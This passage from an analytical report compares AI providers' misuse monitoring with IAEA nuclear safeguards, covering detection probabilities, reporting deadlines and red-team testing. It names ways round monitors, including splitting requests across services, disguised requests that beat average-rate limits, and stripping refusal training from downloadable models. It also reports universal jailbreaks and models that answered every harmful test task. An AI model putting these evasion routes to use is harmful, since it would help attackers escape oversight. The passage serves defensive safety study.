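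The company later found that the attacker had opened a second account. It loosened its referral criteria and said it would have referred the original account under the new ones. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. But the monitoring had worked, and for eight months nobody outside the company who could have investigated knew what it had found.

A threshold of imminent harm suits a threat to attack tomorrow, but it works poorly for a weapon project because the user may need the model's help months before an attack and may never mention a target or date. A provider could set a separate threshold for help with weapons that could kill many people, based on what the user is trying to obtain and how far they have progressed.

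The provider could also borrow the NRC's rule on unresolved alarms by setting a time limit for resolving each worrying case. If staff could neither clear the user nor confirm the misuse by then, they would have to consult a specialised government unit within 24 hours. The provider would need to arrange this contact beforehand, because an ordinary police station may not be able to judge a conversation about virology. Privacy law, which varies between countries, may limit what the provider can share.

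### Tightening or closing the service

If the provider keeps catching serious attackers, others have probably escaped, so stopping individuals is no longer enough. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore propose that once more than three FBI investigations are open, the provider must close its biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable. For example, it could pay for more human review and charge users more to cover the cost.

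The number of open investigations depends on how quickly the FBI works as well as on how many people are attempting misuse. On average, it equals the number opened each year multiplied by the number of years each stays open:

| Investigations opened per year | Average time each stays open | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 4 |
| 12 | 1 month | 1 |

The first service would usually be above the limit and the second usually below it, even though the second has three times as many cases. The FBI may also not tell the provider when it opens or closes an investigation. Counting the serious cases that the provider has confirmed and referred in the past 12 months would avoid both problems.

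The provider also has to define a serious case. Anthropic could not tell whether the roughly 35 research efforts it disclosed in September 2026 were legitimate. The trigger would have applied if the FBI had opened investigations into four of them as suspected weapon projects. If the provider counts only proven weapon projects, the trigger may never apply. As a compromise, the provider could give an unresolved case half the weight of a confirmed one.

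People could also set off the trigger on purpose. Four pranksters, or a group that wanted to harm the provider, could send alarming requests until it had to close a service that many scientists use. Identity checks make this harder, since each person would risk prosecution.

Because closing the biology service is drastic, the provider could respond in steps. After two serious cases in a year, it might double the number of requests that staff read. After four, it might stop accepting new users and limit the most dangerous subjects to people whose institutions vouch for them. It would close the service if further cases showed that these measures had failed, or immediately if a test team found a method that defeated every monitor.

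Some repairs can be faster. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest an automated system that reads jailbreak forums, tries out new methods and produces training examples for the classifiers, with a person approving each update. Attackers could post misleading examples to corrupt the training, so that person should review each update carefully before approving it.

The trigger has to be different for cybercrime, because a provider cannot easily move a general coding model's hacking ability to a separate service. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would estimate the total damage done with the model and introduce stricter measures, such as identity checks for all users, once the estimate passed a limit. This estimate would be rough, since victims often don't know which tools the attacker used.

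Even a mandatory rule of this kind can be delayed. The IAEA Board was required to refer Iran's case but put off doing so for 15 months in the hope that Iran would cooperate. A provider that stands to lose customers will also have a reason to wait. The provider could make the restrictions take effect automatically after a fixed number of days unless a named executive overrules them and explains the decision to an outside auditor.

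### Legal deadlines for reporting

The law already sets some deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, but these don't cover stopping a user. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act gives specific time limits. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, also sets reporting deadlines, as does New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

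| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
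| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, and in New York when the developer determines that one has occurred. A slow internal investigation can therefore delay a report in New York without missing the deadline.

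Most of these rules apply only after something has gone badly wrong. Under California's definition, misuse by a customer generally becomes a critical safety incident only once a catastrophic risk has led to harm. A provider might therefore have nothing to report even if it detected and stopped 50 weapon campaigns in a year, or banned a dangerous user who then continued elsewhere. The NRC, by contrast, hears about an unexplained alarm before anyone knows whether material is missing.

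## Accounting for routes the monitors cannot see

Blocking, banning and calling the police all depend on an alarm, and a provider's monitors can raise one only for activity on its own service. The IAEA had a similar blind spot until the early 1990s, when Iraq and North Korea showed how much nuclear work a government could do without declaring it.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspections of its declared sites had revealed no secret programme. After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider access, and inspectors found undeclared work on enriching uranium, experiments in extracting plutonium and a weapon design, as NTI recounts. Some of this work had gone on near research facilities the agency was already inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards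 and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress.

In principle, the agency could have asked for a special inspection of an undeclared site. But it had no information about where to look.

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. Samples that inspectors took at its plant indicated that it had separated plutonium more than once, so it probably had more than it declared. The agency asked to see what appeared to be stores of nuclear waste, which could have settled the question, but North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused again, and the agency's Board found it in non-compliance.

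The hidden plutonium had left traces at a site the inspectors could visit. Iraq's programme had no obvious links to its declared sites, so better measurements at those sites would probably not have exposed it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that making sure states had no undeclared facilities was probably more important than slightly improving the checks at declared ones.

The agency's public statements had not made this gap obvious. Its statement for 1986, which NTI reproduces, concluded that "nuclear material under Agency safeguards" had remained in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. A reader could easily miss that this conclusion covered only material the agency knew about. An AI provider that reports finding no weapon campaigns should say that it looked only at its own service.

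### What the IAEA added

Until 1991, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declarations were correct. After that, they also had to check whether the declarations were complete, and in 1993 the agency started a reform programme to find out how.

One new method was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles too small to see. If a plant has declared that it makes only low enriched uranium, a particle of highly enriched uranium is a reason to ask questions. Under its existing agreements, the agency could take these samples and make unannounced inspections at declared facilities.

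Other measures needed new legal authority. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then declare much more about its nuclear activities, including related manufacturing and trade, and let inspectors visit nuclear-related places beyond its declared facilities. By 2020, 136 states had a protocol in force, including 54 of the 63 states with nuclear facilities and safeguards on all their nuclear material.

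For a state without a protocol, the IAEA will say only that it found no sign that the state had diverted its declared material. If the state has a protocol, the agency can eventually draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use, though the checking this requires can take years. In 2018 the agency had reached that conclusion for 42 of the 53 states that had nuclear facilities, a protocol and a full safeguards agreement.

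Even with its new powers, the IAEA relies on other governments for information. NTI considers it unrealistic to expect the agency to find hidden activities without help, and notes that such information was very important in most, if not all, cases of non-compliance. The agency has to treat these tips as questionable until it can confirm them, since a government may have its own reasons for accusing a rival.

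The significant quantity is also of little use in this search. A state breaks its agreement by using even a small amount of undeclared material to develop enrichment, so inspectors look for signs of activity instead of a missing 8 kg. An AI provider cannot count the answers a user got elsewhere, but it may see traces of them, such as a first question that makes sense only if the user has already finished the early stages of a dangerous project.

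### Planning for the whole state

The IAEA now plans safeguards for each state as a whole. Its analysts list the technically plausible acquisition paths, break each path into steps, and set an objective to detect each step. According to the IAEA's glossary, each objective has a performance target, such as a detection probability.

The steps in the table come from a four-step example path in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The detection probabilities are invented.

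| Step | Where it happens | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium from a processing plant | Declared site | 90% |
| Make the uranium into pieces for a reactor | Hidden site | 10% |
| Irradiate the pieces to produce plutonium | Declared research reactor | 50% |
| Extract the plutonium | Hidden site | 20% |

If the checks are independent, the chance of detecting at least one step is 1 − (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8), or about 96%. If the state instead uses uranium and a reactor that it never declared, and the agency has only a 10% chance of detecting each of those steps, the chance of detecting at least one step falls to 42%. The checks at the declared plant and reactor are as good as before, but this path avoids them.

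Analysts can therefore use the weakest path to decide where to add effort. The IAEA gives priority to steps involving material that is easy to use in a weapon, and also considers how many paths each objective covers. A check on a step that many paths share is more useful than an equally good check on a step that a state can easily avoid.

### Flexible plans or uniform rules

The agency's main argument for planning this way is that it makes better use of limited effort. In the five years before its 2014 report, the material under safeguards grew by 14% and the agency had 136 more facilities and other locations to check, but its resources did not grow to match. Under the older Safeguards Criteria, the agency assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. It wanted to concentrate instead on the steps that mattered most in each country.

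According to NTI, several governments objected in 2012 that the agency had not described the concept properly or sought the Board's formal approval. Some feared it could produce subjective and politically motivated conclusions.

The IAEA replied that it would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It would consider only six factors, all based on facts about the state, such as its nuclear industry and the quality of its accounting. The path analysis would cover what a state was technically able to do, without judging its intentions. In 2014 the agency's member states settled the immediate dispute with a resolution requiring the agency to stay within existing safeguards agreements and consult the states concerned.

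The critics still have a reasonable point about transparency. In 1990 the agency gave its member states the Safeguards Criteria so that they could judge whether its checks were credible. The newer plans are internal documents, so one government cannot easily tell whether a neighbour with similar plants gets similar scrutiny. One of the six factors is how well the state cooperates. The agency can record facts such as late reports, but it has to decide how much they matter.

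A more serious weakness of uniform rules was that inspectors could follow them perfectly at declared sites and still miss a programme like Iraq's. The agency has kept part of both approaches. In 2014 it planned to keep the Criteria as the main basis for checks at declared facilities in states for which it had not drawn the broader conclusion.

AI providers could combine the two in a similar way. They could publish a minimum standard for every service and add extra checks for routes that look weak. An outside auditor could review the details of those checks and judge whether the provider had good reasons for choosing them.

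### The routes an AI provider cannot see

| Route | Why the provider misses it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| A downloadable model on the user's own computers | No company sees the requests | Sellers of laboratory supplies, police, acquaintances |
| Another company's service | The provider has no access to it | The other company, if it monitors well |
| A stolen copy of a leading model | The thief runs it privately | The developer, if it discovers the theft |
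| Work divided among several services | Each company sees only part of the campaign | Companies that share information |

Model theft could be the most dangerous of these routes, because the thief gets the leading model without waiting for others to catch up. But probably few groups could steal one, and fewer could run it without attracting attention.

Splitting harmful requests across services affects some kinds of monitoring more than others. Suppose a user spreads 100 harmful requests evenly over five services, each with an independent 5% chance of catching any one request. Each service has a 64% chance of catching the user, and the chance that at least one does is still 99.4%. But if each service instead counted one point per request and acted at 100 points, the user would reach only a fifth of the limit on each. And if one company banned the user, the other four accounts would stay open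 unless it warned the other companies.

The effect is worse if the user does most of the work on an unmonitored model. If only ten of the 100 requests go to a monitored service, its chance of catching the user falls to 40%.

### How far downloadable models trail

Developers of downloadable, or open-weight, models publish the numerical settings that make the models work, so anyone can run or change them. Researchers measure how far these models trail closed models by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score.

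*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability, and *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. Three other estimates concern cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published two of them, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* in December 2026. Barry wrote the third, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI.

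| Measure | Downloadable model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days | Raschka |
| Length of tasks completed | Best available | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Simulated attacks on better-defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | AISI |
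| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

The lag in late 2026 is therefore between three and seven months, depending on the model and the skill. In most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks. These comparisons are with closed models that the public or testers could already use, so the lag behind the developers' unreleased models may be longer.

The risk from downloadable models can grow even if they stay the same distance behind closed ones, because the best downloadable model keeps getting more capable. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By November, anyone could download its successor, which did as well in AISI's simulated attacks as a leading closed model from June.

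There is less evidence on biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same general score as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic judged to have reached its CB-1 level for help with known chemical or biological weapons. Equal general scores do not prove equal skill in biology, but they make it unsafe to assume that only monitored services offer this kind of help.

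### What is known of their safeguards

The available tests found very little resistance to misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the safety group SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, had published no safety framework for the model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks either.

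AISI explains that people who have a copy of a model can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The developer also cannot monitor or recall private copies, or ban the people using them.

Another safety group, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix it after someone reports a problem, but the developer of a downloadable model has to do most of its safety work before release.

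Any limit on downloadable models would have to take their advantages into account. Organisations can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it not to change. Researchers also use such models to study AI safety.

### The effect on the overall figure

Let u be the share of campaigns that use only unmonitored routes, and d the detection probability on the monitored ones. The overall detection probability is:

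(1 − u) × d

If u is 40% and d is 99%, the result is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59%. The 40% is illustrative because nobody knows the real share.

| Share of campaigns on unmonitored routes | Overall, if monitors detect 90% | Overall, if monitors detect 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 81% | 89% |
| 40% | 54% | 59% |
| 70% | 27% | 30% |

If monitors cannot see 40% of campaigns, perfect monitoring of the rest would raise the overall detection probability only from 59% to 60%. Extending the existing monitoring to a quarter of the hidden campaigns would raise it to 69%.

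### What a path analysis for AI would add

A path analysis would start with everything an attacker needs, of which advice from an AI model is only one part. It would list the ways to get each part, estimate the chance of detection at each step, and look for the path with the lowest overall chance of detection. One AI provider cannot do this well alone, but a government body could combine information from AI companies, the police and sellers of laboratory supplies.

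In biology, some of the best checks may be on physical steps. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A project that needs such DNA has to get it somewhere, whichever AI model gave the advice, so ordering it is the kind of shared step the IAEA would prioritize.

Suppose checks on DNA orders have an independent 50% chance of catching any biological campaign. With 40% of campaigns on unmonitored AI routes and 99% detection on the rest, the overall figure becomes:

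0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 99.5% ≈ 80%

A mediocre check on a shared step therefore adds about 20 percentage points, while improving the AI monitors from 99% to 99.9% would add about half a point.

The DNA check has gaps of its own, since not every company screens its orders and some projects may not need to order DNA. It also comes after the user has received at least some of the advice. A government would have to set a target for this check too, and estimate how many orders go to companies that do not screen.

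Cyberattacks may involve no comparable purchase. Defenders can instead use the months before downloadable models gain an ability to repair the software it threatens, which is why AISI describes this lag as preparation time. A four-month lag helps only organisations that can find and fix their weaknesses in that time.

### Whether one provider's goal is still worth having

If a provider improves its monitoring, some attackers will move to unmonitored routes, so the share of campaigns on those routes will rise. The next table shows an invented example with 100 campaigns, of which 60 start on a leading model and 40 on downloadable ones. It assumes that detection always stops a campaign, and that an undetected campaign succeeds 10% of the time on the leading model and 4% of the time on a downloadable one.

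| Monitoring of the leading model | Campaigns that leave it | Campaigns detected | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% detection | 0 | 30 | 4.6 |
| 99% detection | 0 | 59 | 1.7 |
| 99% detection | 30 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 99% detection | 60 | 0 | 4.0 |

In the third row, the provider detects no more campaigns than it did with the weaker monitors, but the expected number of successes falls from 4.6 to 2.8 because monitoring pushes attackers towards a worse tool. A provider that judged itself only by how many campaigns it caught would miss this benefit.

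If all 60 campaigns switch to the downloadable model, stricter monitoring reduces the number of successes only if each campaign's chance of success with that model is below 5%, half the 10% chance with the leading model. If the chance is 10% with both models, the expected number of successes would rise from 7 to 10, because the attackers would have left a service that used to catch half of them.

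Not everyone will move, because some users will not know about the alternatives or will not trust them, and the largest downloadable models need expensive computers. Many people would have to rent those computers or use a company that runs the model for them, and that company could monitor its customers.

After 1991, the IAEA faced the same question about its checks at declared sites. The Office of Technology Assessment advised against neglecting them, because diversion would be more attractive if it became easy. Safeguards had also made it harder for a state to use its declared plants for weapons. A state that avoids safeguards has to build hidden plants, which takes time and money and gives others more chances to notice. Someone avoiding an AI provider's monitoring can download a model with far less effort, so the provider gets less of this benefit.

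One provider's goal is therefore most valuable while its model can do something dangerous that downloadable models cannot. At the current lag between them, that period may last only a few months for any one ability. The provider should publish its detection probability with its best estimate of the share of campaigns that use its service, and review both when a comparable model can be downloaded.

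## Testing whether the goals are met

A provider can calculate the probability that its monitoring will detect misuse, but only tests can show whether the monitoring achieves that figure. The IAEA has the same problem with its inspections and checks its own work in several ways.

### How the IAEA checks its own work

The IAEA's sampling plans depend on how accurate its measurements are, so it estimates their accuracy from past inspections. Inspectors measure items that the plant operator has already measured and record the differences. Analysts then use the differences from many inspections to estimate the operator's and the inspectors' measurement errors. They call these estimates performance values and calculate them separately for each plant, group of similar items and measurement method.

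Suppose the operator's measurements have a random error of 4% and the inspectors' have one of 3%. If the errors are independent, the differences between the two sets of measurements should have a standard deviation of 5%, because √(4² + 3²) = 5. If the standard deviation is actually 8%, at least one side is measuring less accurately than the analysts assumed.

An AI provider can compare its monitors' scores with its reviewers' judgements of the same accounts. Agreement doesn't prove that both are right, because well-disguised misuse may fool both. IAEA inspectors can test a scale with an object of known weight. The closest AI equivalent is a simulated misuse campaign that the provider runs itself and knows should be caught.

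Inspectors may achieve a lower detection probability than they planned. In the earlier example of 100 containers, they had to check 44 for a 90% chance of detection. If a broken crane lets them reach only 36, and their instrument detects 90% of the empty containers they check, the chance of detection falls to roughly 80%.

For each state with its own safeguards plan, the agency's evaluators ask whether the year's planned activities were enough to meet the objectives, whether inspectors carried them out, and whether the work was good enough to reach the planned level. An AI provider could fail on any of these points. Its plan might leave out a new product, its reviewers might fall behind, or they might read the right accounts and miss the signs of misuse.

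The IAEA does most of this evaluation internally. Committees within its safeguards department review the evaluation of each state. According to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020), other staff also peer-reviewed 21 annual plans and the evaluations of five of the 183 states that the agency evaluated.

### The record of meeting goals

The IAEA used to report how often it met its goals. In *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017), Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, compares the annual reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015.

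In 2000 the agency gave separate results for two goals at each plant. The quantity goal covered the checks needed to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, and the timeliness goal covered the regular checks for abrupt diversion. Inspectors fully met a goal if they satisfied all the relevant criteria. They partially met the timeliness goal if they carried out the required checks in more than 70% of the intervals and overran certain other time limits by no more than 30%. At a plant that needed monthly checks, they therefore had to complete the checks in at least nine months out of 12 to partially meet the goal.

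By 2010 the agency reported only one combined result for each type of plant. The last column of the table adds up the results for the four groups of states in that year's report.

| Type of plant | Quantity goal fully met, 2000 | Timeliness goal fully met, 2000 | Objectives met, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 86% | 85% | 92% |
| Reprocessing plants | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| Enrichment plants | 67% | 89% | 79% |
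| Conversion and fuel fabrication plants | 90% | 100% | 79% |
| Other facilities | 92% | 88% | 93% |

The percentages for reprocessing and enrichment are based on only a few plants, and the change of method makes the two years hard to compare. The report for 2015 gave no such results.

These percentages show how often inspectors completed the required work, not the probability of detection. Inspectors could satisfy every criterion at a large reprocessing plant and still be unable to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, because the measurements there are too uncertain. A missed goal is not evidence of diversion. When inspectors missed one, the agency looked for the reason and, where necessary, asked the state to correct the problem.

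An AI provider should therefore publish how many test campaigns its system caught, as well as how often its staff met their deadlines.

### What the public can see

The full annual report goes to the IAEA's member states. The Board normally authorises the public release of only a short statement of conclusions and some background (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). However, some full reports have leaked. Someone gave the report for 2012 to the media, and Joyner (2018), in *2017 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, published one he had received from a source in Vienna.

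The part of the report for 2019 meant for release mentions in general terms that some national authorities had problems giving inspectors access. According to the restricted part, three states kept inspectors out of certain areas of declared plants, so the agency could not verify that these areas contained no undeclared material. Five others did not provide timely access, or the equipment or services that inspectors needed. One of the three disputes was resolved during the year.

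Counts of the agency's activities are also public. In 2025 it verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua. Like an AI provider's count of banned accounts, these figures measure the agency's effort but not how much it would have missed.

The agency has good reasons for some of this secrecy, since it holds confidential information about the plants it inspects. But in its report for 2000, it analysed every missed goal without naming the plant or the country. An AI provider could do the same for test campaigns that escaped detection. It could report, for example, that three escaped because reviewers were too slow and one because the monitors missed a disguise, without describing the disguise.

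The IAEA does not let a state judge its own compliance, even though the agency's public reporting is incomplete. The plant operator measures the nuclear material, a national authority keeps the country's accounts, and the IAEA checks them. The separation is imperfect because some national authorities are not independent of the operators they supervise. An AI provider, by contrast, usually builds the monitors, designs the tests, grades the results and decides what to publish.

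### From red-team tests to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues, who used a simulation to argue that a one-month correction period is short enough, also describe how a developer could test its safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. They use a hypothetical developer and the following steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone would need to ask in order to cause a particular kind of harm.
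2. The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, to obtain answers to these requests. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards.
4. A separate team tests how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.
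5. The developer adds the time lost to bans, combines the testers' curves and extends them to cover longer efforts than it could test.
6. It puts the combined curve into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the AI system adds to the risk.
7. It sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a stated limit.

The developer tests bans separately because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, they keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. Suppose a tester gets 20 requests answered in 15 hours and would have been banned three times. If a new account takes eight hours to obtain, the developer records 39 hours. Some ways of getting an account are illegal, so experts have to estimate how long those would take.

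The testers need a strong reason to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying them large sums if they get past the safeguards, and making sure they own no shares in the company. The testers should be more skilled on average than the people they stand in for and have at least the same resources.

The uplift model uses the risk formula given earlier, written here in full, to calculate the expected damage per year, R:

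R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- t is the time a person spends on an attempt before succeeding or giving up.
- f(t) describes how common attempts of each length are (the probability density of t).
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it.

The integral is the average chance of success across attempts of every length. The developer calculates R once for a world without its AI system and once for a world with the safeguarded system. The uplift, U, is the difference:

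U = R(with the safeguarded system) − R(without the system)

To find p(t) for the safeguarded system, the developer starts from the chance of success with an unprotected model and adds the delay that the red team measured:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success without safeguards, p_post is the chance with them, r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number of requests a person makes per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. Someone who has received r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but takes longer to get those answers when there are safeguards.

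The table shows an invented example in which safeguards make every stage take three times as long, so someone who spends 90 days on an attempt gets only as far as they would in 30 days using the model without safeguards.

| Time spent | Share of attempts | Chance of success without AI | With an unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
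| 180 days | 20% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Average | | 0.35% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

With 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the expected damage is $70 million a year without AI, $480 million with the unprotected model and $140 million with safeguards. The safeguards reduce the uplift, meaning the expected damage the model adds, from $410 million to $70 million a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit the developer set beforehand.

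### What the safety case has to prove

The safety case's main claim is that the AI system adds no more than the permitted risk. To support this claim, the developer has to show that the system could exceed the limit only by helping novices along the route the developer tested. The developer must also show that the risk stays below the limit while the safeguards and the rules for responding to problems are in place, and that the developer will keep them in place.

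Breaking the argument into separate claims makes it easier to criticize. A critic who thinks the requests were unrepresentative, or the testers too weak, can point to the claim they dispute. But for several claims, including the numbers in the uplift model and the choice of requests, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment". The result depends heavily on who the experts are and whether the company employs them.

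The example also covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It leaves out trained scientists and well-funded groups, although earlier sections suggested that skilled adversaries are the most likely to escape detection.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a representative set of requests is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, on the assumption that a user who cannot get help with those cannot get help with the rest. They also warn against making every estimate pessimistic, because that could cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Doubling the estimates of a, D and the average chance of success, for example, multiplies the estimated risk by eight.

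The method treats a ban as a delay, so it does not produce a detection probability. But a developer that follows it already records when it would have banned each tester, and can use those records to calculate how many testers it would have caught before they obtained a dangerous amount of help.

### Turning tests into a detection probability

Each trial in this calculation should be a whole campaign. Before it starts, the provider sets the amount of help that counts as dangerous and the deadline for acting. The trial counts as a miss if the tester obtains that amount before the provider detects and stops the campaign.

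Suppose testers run 60 independent campaigns and the provider detects all of them. If the true detection probability were 95%, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, and it would be even smaller if the detection probability were lower. The provider can therefore claim a detection probability of at least about 95%, with 95% confidence. It cannot claim 99% with the same confidence, which would require about five times as many trials without a miss.

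The general formula for n trials without an escape is:

lower bound on the detection probability = 0.05^(1/n)

The escape rate could be as high as roughly 3/n. The table shows how many trials a provider needs to support a claim with 95% confidence.

| Detection probability claimed | Trials needed if none escapes | Trials needed if one escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
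| 99.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 99.95% | 5,990 | 9,486 |

The provider has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, the stated confidence is too high.

The last row is the target required in the earlier example of a service with 200 campaigns a year. If each trial took 40 hours, 5,990 trials would take about 240,000 hours, or a year's work for 120 people. A provider could feasibly run 59 or perhaps 299 trials, but it would need new ones whenever a new model or monitor changed the probability of detection.

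Trials are often not independent. If six testers run ten campaigns each and every tester uses one method throughout, the provider may have learned only whether it can catch six methods. Six trials without a miss support a detection probability of 61%. The provider should therefore recruit many separate teams and count the teams as well as the campaigns.

Even independent trials can give a misleading average. Suppose the 60 campaigns cover six different ways of disguising a project, with ten trials of each. The 95% bound applies to an adversary who is equally likely to use any of the six. A real adversary may know which one works best, and ten clean trials support a bound of only 74% for any single disguise. As with the spent fuel assemblies, the provider should plan for the adversary's best choice and run extra trials where its monitoring looks weakest.

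### What published tests have found

Providers and governments have published results from several large red-team exercises, though mostly about how hard it is to get harmful answers. The figures below come from two papers on Anthropic's safeguards, *Constitutional Classifiers* and *Constitutional Classifiers++*; Anthropic's account of a public challenge in February 2025; and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

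| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers | 183 people, about 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge on a revised version | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | About 1,700 hours | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |
| AISI's test of an earlier model | About 10 minutes of expert work | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse |
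| AISI's test of a model released six months later | More than 7 hours of expert work | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse |

By the same 3/n approximation, the first result, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, is consistent with a true rate of one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, people outside the company who spent 10,000 hours trying might find ten. The first version also refused too many harmless requests for practical use, so Anthropic revised it before the public challenge. A clean result for one version of the safeguards does not carry over to the next, and someone found a universal jailbreak in the revised version during the challenge.

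By the time of its report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is still a large improvement and would deter some casual users. It would not stop a determined person with a week to spend, unless the provider noticed the attempts.

Anthropic also tested its revised classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. This is a useful measure of blocking, but a fixed set of attempts can't adapt after each failure as people can.

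These figures don't measure the chance of detecting a campaign, because they don't show whether a blocked user would have been banned or would have tried again. They also predate the leading models of late 2026. To test a detection goal, the provider would have to keep its account monitoring and human review on and record when each tester was caught.

### Numerical limits in company frameworks

Most leading developers have published frameworks that describe when a model needs stronger safeguards, but few set a numerical standard for how well those safeguards must work. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) is an exception. It set a release criterion that the system should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests.

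An outsider can check a limit like this fairly easily by testing single requests. But the limit does not cap the total help a user can get. If the system answers 5% of a user's requests, someone who sends 2,000 can expect 100 answers. If the provider suspends accounts after ten refusals, the same user can expect an average of only about half an answer before losing the account. The limit is much more valuable when the provider combines it with monitoring.

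The average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test contains 960 blunt requests and 40 disguised ones. A system that refuses all the blunt requests and answers all the disguised ones has an answer rate of 4% and passes, although anyone who knows the disguise can get its answers. A provider should set a separate limit for each method of attack.

Other companies' frameworks rely on judgement. Anthropic's 2025 framework required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and OpenAI's required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that its members' frameworks list general methods, such as refusal training and monitoring, but do not specify which suit biological risks well.

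A company could reasonably avoid setting a numerical target, because it may improve its score on a fixed test without making misuse any harder, and nobody yet knows which answer rate corresponds to an acceptable risk. But without a target, the company can decide after seeing the results that its safeguards were good enough. It could reduce this problem by stating before the test how many trials it will run, what counts as an escape and how many escapes would delay the release.

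### Who could verify the claims

A customer or government cannot repeat most of these tests without the provider's cooperation. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She considers how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start.

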